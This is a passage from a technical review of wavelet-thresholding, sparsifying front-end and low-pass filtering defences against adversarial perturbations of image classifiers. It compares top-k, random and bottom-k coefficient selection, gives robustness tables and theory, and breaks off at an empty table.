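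Where such a perturbation lies again depends on the measure. If a band has energy E and the attacker changes its gain by g, the perturbation in that band has energy g²E. In absolute terms, it is largest where the sound is loudest, usually at low frequencies for speech. Relative to the sound, it is at most ε in every band. It doesn't change cosine similarity. Selecting coefficients by size wouldn't undo it, because a change of gain leaves the same coefficients largest within a band.

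### Wavelet selection on recordings

None of these audio studies deletes wavelet coefficients, and the 22 transformations that Chen, Zhao and colleagues list include no wavelet method. The studies also don't compare top-k, bottom-k and random-k selection on recordings, although researchers have made that comparison on images.

Audio classifiers can also use wavelets without denoising. Instead of the usual spectrogram, a classifier can take a wavelet spectrogram as input, which shows the strength of the wavelet coefficients over time and scale. This doesn't require deleting coefficients or rebuilding the recording. If such a classifier is robust, its robustness comes from the features and the training, so we can't infer from it whether deleting coefficients removes adversarial noise.

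The closest audio evidence for selection by magnitude comes from the psychoacoustic filter in *DOMPTEUR*. This filter forced attackers who knew about it to use far louder noise, while narrowing the band-pass filter did not. But it works on a spectrogram, sets its threshold according to human hearing, and relies on a recogniser trained with the filter in place. A top-k rule on wavelet coefficients has none of these features by default.

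Keeping only the largest 10% of the detail coefficients would also work differently on speech than on photographs. Three levels of the DWT turn one second of audio into 14,000 detail coefficients and 2,000 approximation coefficients, the latter covering everything below 1,000 Hz. The rule would keep 1,400 of the detail coefficients. More than half of the 14,000 belong to the band above 4,000 Hz, but speech is so weak there that most of the 1,400 would probably come from the lower bands. The rule would then act much like a low-pass filter, except during loud consonants such as "s". It would leave the approximation coefficients unchanged, and 23% of the energy in the perturbations against Qwen2-Audio lay in the range they cover.

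## Which detail coefficients should be kept: the largest, the smallest or a random set?

Nayak and colleagues compared keeping the largest, the smallest and a random set of detail coefficients on CIFAR-10. Keeping the largest worked best by a wide margin, both on clean images and under attack. Their results fit the explanation that the small coefficients hold almost none of the picture, so keeping only those is hardly different from keeping no detail at all. This explanation is simpler and fits better than their own, which is that the small coefficients are the ones contaminated by noise.

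### The wavelet noise remover

The denoiser, called the wavelet noise remover, applies a two-level Daubechies DWT, keeps all the approximation coefficients and the largest k percent of the detail coefficients, and then inverts the transform.

For CIFAR-10 they use k = 16, which they chose by checking how often denoising changed the classifier's predictions. For a 32-by-32 channel with the Haar wavelet, this keeps about 154 of the 960 detail coefficients. Adding the 64 approximation coefficients gives 218 of 1,024, or 21%.

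The comparison varied only which 16% of the detail coefficients the denoiser kept. It left out the network that the full defence adds to restore lost detail. The classifier, an early convolutional network called AlexNet, was not retrained on denoised images. Two attackers each had a budget of 8/255 and computed perturbations on a substitute trained to imitate the denoiser and classifier together. One attacker's substitute was a smaller network, AlexNet-half. The other's used the same architecture as the target, AlexNet, which made the attacks stronger.

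| Detail kept | Clean | PGD (AlexNet-half) | AutoAttack (AlexNet-half) | PGD (AlexNet) | AutoAttack (AlexNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (no denoiser) | 82.58% | 4.53% | 11.65% | 2.19% | 8.55% |
| Largest 16% | 77.92% | 24.55% | 34.02% | 14.04% | 21.34% |
| Random 16% | 42.58% / 42.92% | 11.74% | 19.77% | 7.52% | 14.29% |
| Smallest 16% | 31.25% | 7.32% | 12.57% | 4.84% | 10.92% |
| None | 31.19% | – | – | 4.68% | 9.35% |

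The random rule has two clean accuracies, one from each attacker's experiment, presumably because the random draws differed. Both attacks were tuned to a substitute model. AutoAttack did less damage than PGD in every row, although it is the stronger attack when run directly on the target.

Top-k has the highest robust accuracy in every column, but also by far the highest clean accuracy of the three rules. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives roughly the share of correctly classified images that the system still classifies correctly under attack. Against AutoAttack from AlexNet-half, that share is 44% for the largest coefficients, 46% for a random set and 40% for the smallest. Against AutoAttack from AlexNet, the shares are 27%, 33% and 35%, in the same order. Without a denoiser, the shares for these two attacks are 14% and 10%. Top-k does best against PGD from AlexNet-half, where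 the shares are 32%, 28% and 23%. Overall, the three rules weakened the attacks by similar amounts, and the main difference was how many clean images the classifier could still recognise.

A picture also stays recognisable with far fewer coefficients if they are the largest ones. When the denoiser kept only the largest 1% of the detail coefficients, about ten per channel, clean accuracy was 42.75%, the same as when it kept a random 16%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly higher than with the random set, at 21.41% and 15.80% for the two attackers.

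The comparison gives top-k an advantage, because Nayak and colleagues chose the 16% retention rate by testing top-k, and a random rule might do better at a higher rate. They also compared the three rules at only one retention rate, on one dataset and with one classifier.

Their supplement also compares selecting by magnitude with selecting by frequency. A low-pass Fourier filter with a radius of 11 gave 79.14% clean accuracy, close to top-k's 77.92%. Under AutoAttack from the two substitutes, its accuracy was only 20.47% and 10.97%, against 34.02% and 21.34% for top-k. If the radius counts cycles across the image, the filter keeps 377 of the 1,024 Fourier coefficients, or 37%. Top-k would then have kept nearly the same clean accuracy with a little over half as many coefficients, which left less room for noise.

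The type of wavelet mattered much less. With the complete defence, including the network that restores detail, robust accuracy under AutoAttack from AlexNet-half ranged from 50.6% to 51.9% across Daubechies, biorthogonal and Coiflet wavelets.

### Are the small coefficients the contaminated ones?

Nayak and colleagues observe that the approximation coefficients are large and that the attack changes them least. They infer by analogy that large detail coefficients should also be less contaminated, and they support this with a plot of the "normalized difference" between clean and attacked coefficients in each band. If the normalisation divides by the clean coefficients, the plot is another relative measure, and even noise spread equally across the coefficients would look worst in the small ones.

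Huang and colleagues base their purifier on a similar premise. They divide the Fourier spectrum into bands, compute the average magnitude M of each, and give the band a weight of 1/(M^γ + ε₀), where γ controls how sharply the weights differ and the small constant ε₀ prevents division by zero. Weak bands get large weights, and the weights determine where the purifier adds more of its own noise. But a band with a low average can still contain a few large coefficients from a sharp edge, so we can't use this premise to choose which coefficients to keep within a band.

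A small example shows that top-k can work best even if every coefficient has the same amount of noise. Take four detail coefficients, 4, 2, 0.3 and 0, and add noise of 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The attacked coefficients are 4.5, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5. Each has a noise energy of 0.25, so keeping any two keeps half of the noise energy. But the clean detail energy is 16 + 4 + 0.09 + 0 = 20.09, and the largest two coefficients hold 20 of it.

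With an orthonormal wavelet, the squared distance between the rebuilt image and the clean one has two parts, the energy of the discarded detail and the energy of the kept noise:

error = Σ_discarded w² + Σ_kept n²

where w is a clean coefficient and n is the noise in it.

| Coefficients kept | Detail energy kept | Noise energy kept | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 100% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Largest two | 99.6% | 0.5 | 0.59 |
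| Two at random, on average | 50% | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Smallest two | 0.4% | 0.5 | 20.50 |
| None | 0% | 0 | 20.09 |

By this formula, a coefficient is worth keeping if its detail is larger than its noise. When the noise is equally strong everywhere, that means keeping the largest coefficients. The example therefore shows that the ranking of the three rules doesn't require small coefficients to be more contaminated than large ones. They may still be, because real adversarial noise can be stronger in some coefficients than in others.

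In this example, the attack didn't change the order of the coefficients. A flat patch has no detail of its own, so top-k keeps the largest noise coefficients. If the detail coefficients are pure Gaussian noise, the largest 16% contain 58% of the noise energy, a random 16% contain 16% on average, and the smallest 16% contain about 0.2%. On a blank image, top-k is therefore the worst of the three rules at removing noise, and bottom-k is the best. Top-k works on photographs because most of the coefficients it keeps come from strong edges.

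The same calculation explains why bottom-k is so similar to keeping nothing. Bottom-k keeps only coefficients that are close to zero in the image it receives, so keeping them has nearly the same effect as setting them to zero. The detail coefficients of a photograph roughly follow a Laplace distribution, with many values near zero and a few large ones. Under that distribution, the smallest 16% hold less than 0.1% of the detail energy and the largest 16% hold 72%.

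This fits the clean accuracies, which were 31.25% with the smallest 16% of detail coefficients and 31.19% with none. It also fits the robust accuracies. If these coefficients had contained much harmful noise, putting them back should have made the attack more effective. Instead, accuracy under AutoAttack from AlexNet was slightly higher with them (10.92%) than without them (9.35%), although a difference this small could come from the attacker's substitutes.

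Bottom-k is therefore a poor test of where the contamination is. A direct test would remove the noise from the small coefficients without changing the image, as Niu and colleagues did for whole bands. Nayak and colleagues did not run such a test, but they did show that the classifier can do without the small coefficients. Deleting the smaller half left clean accuracy unchanged at 82.58% and raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 11.65% to 17.34% for the weaker attacker.

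Soft thresholding doesn't always handle noise in the kept coefficients better than hard thresholding. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018), an earlier defence, prefers soft thresholding, citing a better peak signal-to-noise ratio (a measure that rises as the mean squared error falls). In the example, however, soft thresholding with a threshold of 1 turns the attacked details into 3.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The error is 2.59, compared with 0.59 when the largest two are kept unchanged. The noise had already reduced the second coefficient from 2 to 1.5, and soft thresholding reduced it further.

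### Why keeping fewer coefficients weakens an attack

*Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) gives a mathematical argument for keeping the largest coefficients. Its front end, a processing step before the classifier, keeps the K largest coefficients of an image with N pixels and sets the others to zero. Unlike the wavelet noise remover, it ranks the approximation coefficients along with the details, so it can zero those too.

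A linear classifier with weights v, like the linear unit Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain adversarial examples, gives an image x the score v·x. The best attack within an l-infinity budget of ε is ε·sign(v), which shifts the score by about εμN, where μ is the average absolute weight.

Now add the front end. Let the vectors ψ₁, …, ψ_N be the orthonormal basis, so that the k-th coefficient of x is ψₖ·x. Assume that the image has only K non-zero coefficients and that the attack doesn't change which K the front end selects. The front end then returns the image intact, together with the part of the perturbation e that lies in the selected set S:

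x̂ = x + Σ_{k∈S} (ψₖ·e) ψₖ

If the attacker knows the classifier but not the front end, the perturbation is still ε·sign(v), and the score shifts by

ε |Σ_{k∈S} (ψₖ·v)(ψₖ·sign(v))|

The proof treats the weights as independent random numbers with a mean and median of zero. When the product for one coefficient is multiplied out, the terms that combine two different pixels average to zero. The remaining terms give

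E[(ψₖ·v)(ψₖ·sign(v))] = Σₘ ψₖ[m]² · E|vₘ| = μ

because the squares of ψₖ add up to 1. There are K such products, so the total shift is about εμK. The front end has reduced the attack's effect to K/N of its original size. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also show that the shift gets closer to this average, relative to K, as K grows.

The calculated reduction depends on how many coefficients are kept, not on their size, so any other set of K coefficients chosen without regard to the weights or the noise would reduce the attack by the same factor. In the theory, as in the worked example, the reason to keep the largest coefficients is that they preserve the image. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 comparison, where the three rules weakened the attacks by similar amounts but differed greatly in clean accuracy.

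For the wavelet noise remover at k = 16, K/N is about 0.21, so the theory predicts that an attack on a linear classifier loses nearly four-fifths of its effect. The reduction may be smaller for a trained classifier, because training gives larger weights to the coefficients that help to tell the classes apart, and top-K selection tends to keep those coefficients. The coefficients in S would then carry more than their proportional share of the attack.

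An attacker who knows about the front end can aim at the selected coefficients directly. The best perturbation then follows the signs of P, the part of v that lies in the selected set, and the shift is

ε‖P‖₁ ≤ ε Σ_{k∈S} |ψₖ·v| · ‖ψₖ‖₁

This bound is small if each basis vector has a small l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that the shift grows no faster than K times a power of log N if the l1 norms grow no faster than log N and no single weight or basis value becomes too large. A vector confined to a few pixels has a small l1 norm, so they expect wavelets to work better than the DCT. In a 32-by-32 channel, the norm is 2 for a first-level Haar vector, 4 for a second-level one, and about 26 for a typical DCT wave.

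The limit is simpler if the weights are Gaussian. Each pixel of P then has an average absolute size of μ√s, where s is the sum of the selected basis vectors' squared values at that pixel. The average of s over all pixels is K/N, so the total shift is at most √(K/N) of what it was without the front end. For K/N = 2%, an attacker who doesn't know about the front end keeps 2% of the effect, while one who does keeps at most 14%. For the wavelet noise remover, where K/N = 21%, the figures are 21% and at most 46%. Knowing about the front end helps the attacker considerably, even under assumptions that favour the defender.

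### When the attack changes the selection

All of this assumes that the front end selects the same coefficients before and after the attack. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues call this the high-SNR regime (SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio) and give a condition that guarantees it. Let λ be the magnitude of the smallest non-zero coefficient of the clean image and M the largest l1 norm of any basis vector. The selection stays the same if

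λ > 2εM

The attack changes coefficient k by ψₖ·e. Since no pixel changes by more than ε, this change is at most ε‖ψₖ‖₁ ≤ εM. Selected coefficients start at λ or more, so they stay at or above λ − εM, while unselected coefficients start at zero and reach at most εM. If λ > 2εM, then λ − εM > εM, so every selected coefficient is still larger than every unselected one.

For a two-level Haar transform, M is 4 because a second-level vector has values of ±1/4 over 16 pixels. At a budget of 8/255, λ must exceed 2 · 4 · 8/255 = 64/255, or about 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. A sharp edge down the middle of a 2-by-2 block gives a first-level coefficient equal to its contrast, so any such edge in the selection would need a contrast of more than 64/255. A photograph is unlikely to have 154 detail coefficients that large in every channel.

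Photographs also violate the assumption that all the other coefficients are zero. If the largest unselected coefficient has magnitude λ′, the same proof requires λ − λ′ > 2εM. With nearly a thousand details, the 154th and 155th largest will usually be almost equal, so a small perturbation can swap them. Such a swap does little harm by itself, since the two coefficients contribute almost the same amount of energy. The attack can't displace the strongest details, those whose magnitudes exceed λ′ by more than 2εM.

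Gopalakrishnan and colleagues compared the coefficients selected from clean MNIST images with those selected from the attacked versions. The selection was approximately unchanged for most images. The overlap between the two selections had almost the same distribution whether the defence failed or succeeded, so a changed selection can't be the main reason for the failures.

### Results on handwritten digits

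The theory applies most directly to a linear classifier that separates two digits. In *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) used one to tell 3 from 7 on MNIST. They retrained it on images passed through the front end, which kept 2% of the wavelet coefficients, about 16 of 784. The attack budget was 0.25 on a pixel scale of −1 to 1, or about 0.12 on a scale of 0 to 1.

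| Attack | No front end | Largest 2% kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Attacker knows only the classifier | 0% | 97.31% |
| Attacker also knows the front end | 0% | 94.62% |

The paper's white-box accuracy of 94.62% is high for a classifier that an attack with the same budget had reduced to zero accuracy. The theory requires an orthonormal basis, but this experiment used a biorthogonal wavelet, whose basis isn't exactly orthonormal. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues later repeated the task with an orthonormal Daubechies wavelet and a budget of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, and got 98.37% and 95.37% under the two attacks.

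In both papers, the white-box attack did more damage than the other attack at low retention rates but less at high rates. Extra knowledge shouldn't make an attacker weaker, so the attack was flawed. It targeted the coefficients selected from the clean image, but the front end selected them from the attacked image. Recomputing the selection after each step fixes this, and Gopalakrishnan and colleagues found that the corrected attack worked better where the selection was unstable.

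MNIST suits the method unusually well. A digit is a few strokes on a blank background, so keeping only 16 coefficients, about 2% of the total, doesn't reduce clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the approximation coefficients alone make up 6% of the total, but AlexNet's clean accuracy fell to 31% when it received only those. Part of the difference comes from training, because Nayak and colleagues didn't retrain AlexNet for denoised images.

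### From linear classifiers to deep networks

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues extend the argument to deep networks by treating them as approximately linear around each image. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. As long as the same units have positive inputs, the network's output is a linear function of the image, with weights v(x) that depend on which units these are. An attack changes the output by v·e, as before, plus an extra amount for each unit whose input changes sign. The K/N argument covers only the v·e term.

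*Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues, 2018) reports the first tests on a deep network. The tests used a four-layer convolutional network on all ten MNIST digits, with an attack budget of 0.25. Keeping 3% of the coefficients raised accuracy from 8.87% to 84.04% under a single-step attack that used a linear approximation of the network and took the front end into account.

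Stronger attacks gave lower figures, even at a smaller budget. In the longer paper, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues used a budget of 0.2, a different wavelet and a retention rate of 3.5%. The attacker had full knowledge of the front end. They tried different ways of computing the gradient for each attack and report the result from the most damaging one.

| Attack | No front end | Largest 3.5% kept |
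|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.01% | 85.35% |
| One-step attack on the linear approximation | 28.43% | 78.27% |
| Iterative FGSM | 6.34% | 74.97% |
| Iterative attack on the linear approximation | 7.36% | 74.38% |
| FGSM with momentum | 6.99% | 73.55% |
| PGD, best of 100 random starts | 5.12% | 61.04% |

The front end lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 99.31% to 98.97%. But robust accuracy ranged from 85% to 61% depending on the attack, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the protection. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues suggest that PGD's random starts help it flip more switches, which would exploit the part of the network's response that their linear theory leaves out.

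They also tried an l2 attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation without limiting how much each pixel can change. It reduced accuracy to 0.92% with the front end in place. About 94% of the altered images had at least one pixel changed by more than 0.2, so most of these successes fall outside the l-infinity budget they designed the defence for. The result still shows that the protection is specific to that budget.

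### Keeping only the sign of each coefficient

An attacker can still change the coefficients that are selected. In *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021) try to prevent this by discarding the coefficients' exact values. In the worked example, the largest two details are 4 and 2 before the attack and 4.5 and 1.5 after it. If the front end passes on only their signs, its output is the same before and after the attack, but the difference in size between the two details is lost.

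Their front end uses a learned dictionary of small image patterns instead of wavelets. The dictionary is learned from clean CIFAR-10 photographs and has many more patterns than a patch has pixel values. The front end measures how strongly each pattern matches each patch and keeps the T strongest matches per patch. It then sets a threshold of β · ε‖d‖₁ for each pattern d, with β > 1. Since an attack within the budget ε can change a match by at most ε‖d‖₁, it can't push a match of zero over the threshold. A match that passes contributes only its sign, scaled by a constant for that pattern. An attacker can therefore change the resulting code only by adding or removing matches.

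A small network turns the code back into an image-sized input for a ResNet-32 classifier, and the two networks train together on clean images. With T = 15, the results were:

| Training or defence | Clean | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, 0.6 | l1, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.66% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 79.41% | 43.27% | 52.09% | 19.98% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 75.17% | 45.79% | 51.35% | 21.15% |
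| Top 15 matches, signs only | 85.45% | 37.33% | 60.47% | 47.13% |

These results are from white-box attacks with 40 steps and 100 random starts per image. Top-T selection and the sign step block useful gradients, so Bakiskan and colleagues replaced the sign step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and let the gradient pass through the strongest 30 matches instead of only the selected 15. In their tests with only the strongest match kept in each patch, increasing the number of random starts from 10 to 100 lowered robust accuracy from 44.79% to 34.89%.

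The front end did better than adversarial training under the l2 and l1 attacks but worse under the l-infinity attack, even though Bakiskan and colleagues had set its thresholds for l-infinity. They attribute this to the form of the code, since any attack has to switch matches on or off, whereas adversarial training prepares a network mainly for the norm used in training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the largest matches, because the learned dictionary, the sign step and the joint training changed at the same time, and the experiment didn't test random or weak matches.

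## How much of the detail should denoising keep?

Every detail coefficient that a denoiser keeps restores some of the picture and lets in some of the noise. On clean images, accuracy rises with the retention rate until the classifier has all the detail it can use. On attacked images, the classifier can't recognise the picture if the denoiser keeps too few coefficients, and the attack gets through if the denoiser keeps too many, so robust accuracy is highest somewhere in between.

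Nayak and colleagues ran the wavelet noise remover at several retention rates, keeping the largest detail coefficients each time. These results are for the stronger attacker, whose substitute model is an AlexNet like the target, and were obtained without the network that restores lost detail. The second column is the number of coefficients kept in one 32-by-32 channel, including the 64 approximation coefficients but not the few extra coefficients that padding adds at the borders.

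| Detail kept (k) | Coefficients kept, of 1,024 | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 (6%) | 31.19% | 4.68% | 9.35% |
| 1% | 74 (7%) | 42.75% | 8.72% | 15.80% |
| 2% | 83 (8%) | 50.17% | 14.14% | 21.92% |
| 4% | 102 (10%) | 59.14% | 16.03% | 25.08% |
| 8% | 141 (14%) | 69.89% | 18.30% | 27.73% |
| 16% | 218 (21%) | 77.92% | 14.04% | 21.34% |
| 50% | 544 (53%) | 82.58% | 3.33% | 10.44% |
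| 100% (no denoiser) | 1,024 (100%) | 82.58% | 2.19% | 8.55% |

Deleting all the detail gives poor accuracy on both clean and attacked images. *Trans-defense* (2025), which describes a denoising network that combines pixels with wavelet features, rejects that option because the model's predictions depend partly on high frequencies.

Under AutoAttack, the ratio of robust to clean accuracy falls from 44% at k = 2 to 42% at k = 4 and 40% at k = 8, then drops to 27% at k = 16 and 13% at k = 50. Keeping 8% of the detail instead of 2% makes many more pictures recognisable and weakens the protection only slightly. Beyond 8%, the harm from the added noise outweighs the benefit of the added detail.

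Nayak and colleagues chose k = 16, although k = 8 has the higher robust accuracy under both attacks (27.73% against 21.34% for AutoAttack). In return, k = 16 has the higher clean accuracy, 77.92% against 69.89%. Which is better depends on how much weight each kind of accuracy gets. If attacks make up a share p of the inputs, overall accuracy is

(1 − p) · clean accuracy + p · robust accuracy

With the AutoAttack figures, k = 50 is the best of the tested rates when p is below 30%, k = 16 is best between 30% and 56%, and k = 8 is best above that. Few systems would have a third of their inputs attacked. But a mistake under attack may do far more harm than an ordinary one, in which case p should be read as a weight on attacked inputs rather than their frequency.

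But against the weaker attacker, whose substitute was AlexNet-half, k = 16 is slightly better than k = 8 under AutoAttack as well (34.02% vs. 33.04%), so there is no reason to choose 8. Some of this difference could be chance, because the attacker presumably trains a new substitute for each version of the denoiser and the tables give one result per setting.

### The label-consistency rule

A defender could read the best k off a table like the one above, but making it takes labelled test images. Nayak and colleagues assume a defender who has neither the training data nor the model's weights. Their rule for choosing k works with synthetic images and the model's own predictions:

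1. Train a generator to produce images that the model classifies with high confidence, and train a substitute to imitate the model on them.
2. Attack the synthetic images using the substitute's gradients.
3. For each k from 1 to 50, denoise the clean and the attacked synthetic images, keeping the largest k percent of the details.
4. Compare the model's prediction on each denoised image with its prediction on the original clean image. The share of matches is the label consistency rate, written LCR_C(k) for clean images and LCR_A(k) for attacked ones.
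5. Add the two rates to get LCR(k), and compute the rate of change, LCR(k+1) − LCR(k).
6. Choose the k at which the rate of change levels off close to zero.

On CIFAR-10, LCR_C keeps rising with k, while LCR_A peaks and then falls. Their sum grows ever more slowly, and the growth is negligible at k = 16. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs the same size as CIFAR-10's images, the rule gives k = 20, which keeps 256 of 1,024 coefficients. The choice of substitute model hardly affects k. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 gives 16, and AlexNet and AlexNet-half both give 15.

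At the point where the sum stops growing, keeping another percent of detail gains as many matches on clean images as it loses on attacked ones. The rule therefore gives clean and attacked images equal weight, which corresponds to p = 50% in the formula above. Its choice was good by that standard, since clean accuracy plus AutoAttack accuracy is 97.6 at k = 8, 99.3 at k = 16 and 93.0 at k = 50. But the sum changes so little between 8 and 16 that the rule gives little reason to prefer either, even though raising k from 8 to 16 gains 8 points of clean accuracy and loses 6 points of robust accuracy. The choice also depends on how small a growth rate counts as negligible, which Nayak and colleagues judge from a plot.

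The algorithm in the supplement uses a different rule. It ignores clean images and picks the k at which the fewest attacked images change label, which is where LCR_A peaks. The two rules agree only if the clean curve has already flattened where the attacked curve peaks. On the test images, with the AlexNet attacker, minimising errors under attack would have favoured k = 8.

The synthetic images may also bias the rule in two ways. The attack in step 2 does not account for the denoiser, whereas the attackers in the final tests imitated the denoiser and classifier together. This makes the step 2 attack easier to remove, so high retention rates look safer than they are. The generator also produces images that the model classifies confidently, and those predictions may survive the loss of detail better than ordinary ones. That would make low rates look better than they are.

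Moosavi-Dezfooli, Shrivastava and Tuzel (2018), in *Divide, Denoise, and Defend against Adversarial Attacks*, compare settings without running the classifier at all. Their denoiser doesn't use wavelets. It cuts the image into overlapping patches and rebuilds each one as a weighted sum of κ patches from a dictionary, so κ controls the amount of detail much as k does. They compute two quantities on 500 images:

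- The matching rate is the share of patches that come out of the denoiser nearly identical whether the image was clean or attacked.
- The reconstruction error is ‖x − T(x)‖/‖x‖, where T(x) is the denoised version of a clean image x.

Raising κ lowers the reconstruction error, which helps clean accuracy, but it also lowers the matching rate, which hurts robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that reconstruction error was highly correlated with clean accuracy, and matching rate with robustness. A wavelet denoiser could use the same two measures. They would take less computation than label consistency, but they weight all image content equally and don't identify which details the classifier needs.

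### Thresholds based on the noise level

Top-k selection keeps as many coefficients from a flat grey image as from a page of print. A threshold based on the noise level can delete nearly all the coefficients from the grey image and keep many more from the page, but it requires an estimate of the noise.

VisuShrink uses the universal threshold of the statisticians David Donoho and Iain Johnstone, t = σ√(2 ln n). Tsilivis, in *Ideal Spatial Adaptation by Wavelet Shrinkage, a review*, describes the problem it addresses as estimating an unknown function from n evenly spaced measurements, each with independent Gaussian error of mean zero and variance σ². The threshold is roughly the size of the largest of these n errors, so almost no pure noise exceeds it. On average, only 0.2 of 1,024 pure-noise coefficients would be larger. Any image detail below the threshold is removed too.

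Adversarial noise is bounded, unlike Gaussian noise. Suppose each pixel moves up or down by 8 steps out of 255. Then σ is 8 and the universal threshold is about 30 steps. But a first-level Haar coefficient can't move by more than 16 steps, so a threshold of 30 removes image detail between 16 and 30 for no benefit. At the second level the limit is 32 steps, and an attacker can reach it by lining up the changes to 16 pixels, which independent Gaussian noise would almost never do.

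BayesShrink, which Chang, Yu and Vetterli (2000) introduced in *Adaptive Wavelet Thresholding for Image Denoising and Compression*, assumes that the clean coefficients in a band follow a generalised Gaussian distribution, a family that includes the Laplace distribution, and looks for the soft threshold with the smallest expected squared error. A close approximation is

t = σ²/σₓ, where σₓ² = σᵧ² − σ²

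Here σᵧ² is the mean square of the noisy coefficients in the band, σ² is the variance of the noise, and σₓ is the estimated standard deviation of the clean coefficients. If σ² is at least as large as σᵧ², the method estimates that the band contains no image content and sets t to the largest magnitude in the band, which deletes the whole band. On ordinary noise, the method's mean squared error is typically within 5% of that of the best soft threshold chosen with knowledge of the clean image.

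For noise with σ = 0.04 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the threshold is 0.016 in a strong band with σₓ = 0.10. It is 0.04 in a band as strong as the noise (σₓ = 0.04) and 0.08 in a band half as strong as the noise (σₓ = 0.02). The universal threshold for an image of 299 by 299 pixels would be 0.19 in every band.

The subtraction σᵧ² − σ² is valid only if the noise is unrelated to the image. An attacker can break that assumption by shrinking the details that support the correct class. Suppose every clean coefficient in a band is 0.10 or −0.10, and the attack moves each one 0.04 towards zero. The noisy coefficients are 0.06 or −0.06, so σᵧ² is 0.0036 and the estimate of σₓ falls from 0.10 to 0.045. The threshold rises from 0.016 to 0.036, so soft thresholding removes nearly as much useful detail as the attack did and leaves only 0.024 of the original 0.10.

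Mustafa and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial noise doesn't come from a predefined noise model. They use BayesShrink anyway, and in practice their σ is a setting to tune and not a measurement of the noise. They took the value 0.04, about 10 steps out of 255, from *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*. That defence replaces some pixels at random with nearby ones and then applies BayesShrink. Its inventors found σ and two other settings by a linear search on 300 ImageNet images, which they kept out of the final tests. The best settings differed from attack to attack, but they used one combination for all of them. (They call σ a variance, but the formulas make sense only if it is a standard deviation.)

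They also compared several thresholds after pixel deflection. The next table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs that ResNet-50 classified correctly before any attack. SUREShrink uses the threshold that minimises an estimate of the squared error. C&W is an l2 attack that looks for a small perturbation that makes the model misclassify the image by a chosen margin.

| Thresholding | Clean | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | C&W |
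|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 39.5% | 35.9% | 42.5% | 36.8% |
| VisuShrink | 96.1% | 63.8% | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| SUREShrink | 92.1% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 92.8% |
| BayesShrink | 98.9% | 81.5% | 83.7% | 98.0% |

BayesShrink does best throughout, although attackers who knew about pixel deflection later defeated it. The clean accuracy of 39.5% in the first row probably comes from a threshold that was far too high, not from hard thresholding itself, which deletes no more coefficients than soft thresholding at the same threshold.

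### Cutting off the high frequencies instead

Using a low-pass filter means choosing where to cut the spectrum instead of how many coefficients to keep. Nayak and colleagues compared a Fourier low-pass filter with top-k selection, and the label-consistency rule gave a radius of 11 for the filter.

| Denoiser | Clean | PGD (AlexNet-half) | AutoAttack (AlexNet-half) | PGD (AlexNet) | AutoAttack (AlexNet) |
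|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier, radius 11 | 79.14% | 10.86% | 20.47% | 4.03% | 10.97% |
| Wavelet, k = 16 | 77.92% | 24.55% | 34.02% | 14.04% | 21.34% |
| Wavelet, k = 50 | 82.58% | 8.23% | 17.34% | 3.33% | 10.44% |

The wavelet denoiser with k = 16 has higher robust accuracy than the filter but keeps fewer coefficients, so this comparison doesn't show whether wavelets would still be better with an equal number. If the filter is a circle, it keeps 377 coefficients, which matches the wavelet denoiser at k = 33. Linear interpolation between the results for k = 16 and k = 50 gives AutoAttack accuracies of about 26% and 16% for the two attackers at k = 33, still higher than the filter's 20.47% and 10.97%.

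If the filter is a square window, however, it keeps 23 × 23 = 529 coefficients, nearly as many as wavelets keep at k = 50. Compared with those wavelets, the filter has slightly higher robust accuracy but lower clean accuracy. So there is good evidence that wavelets do better at equal clean accuracy, but whether they do better with an equal number of coefficients depends on the filter's shape.

The pixel deflection experiments include a similar comparison between BayesShrink, a wavelet denoiser, and JPEG compression, which rounds off DCT coefficients. Used without pixel deflection, JPEG did better than BayesShrink against five of six attacks (for example, 49.1% vs. 40.6% under FGSM). BayesShrink did better against the sixth, C&W (95.4% vs. 85.5%), and on clean images (98.7% vs. 96.1%). BayesShrink changed the images less, which helped when the attack was weak but hurt when it was strong.

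*Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components* describes a low-pass filter built into the network. The filter takes the Fourier transform of the image, keeps every coefficient whose horizontal and vertical frequencies are both at most r, sets the rest to zero and transforms back. On an N-by-N image, this keeps (2r + 1)² of the N² coefficients. The classifier, a ResNet-18, was trained on the filtered images, so it learned to work without the missing frequencies.

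The stated reason for the filter is that the energy of clean images is concentrated at low frequencies, while the energy of PGD perturbations is nearly uniform across frequencies. If uniform means equal energy per coefficient, the filter removes noise in proportion to the area of the spectrum it cuts off. For example, with N = 299 and r = 74, it would keep about a quarter of the noise energy and most of the image's energy. This works even if the noise isn't concentrated at high frequencies, as long as it is less concentrated at low frequencies than the image is.

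The filter was an entry in a 2019 competition on product images in 110 classes. The attacks were generated using models without access to the defended network. A defense scored zero for an image it misclassified and the average l2 size of the perturbation for one it classified correctly, so it earned more points for classifying images correctly under larger perturbations.

| Defence | Score |
|---|---|
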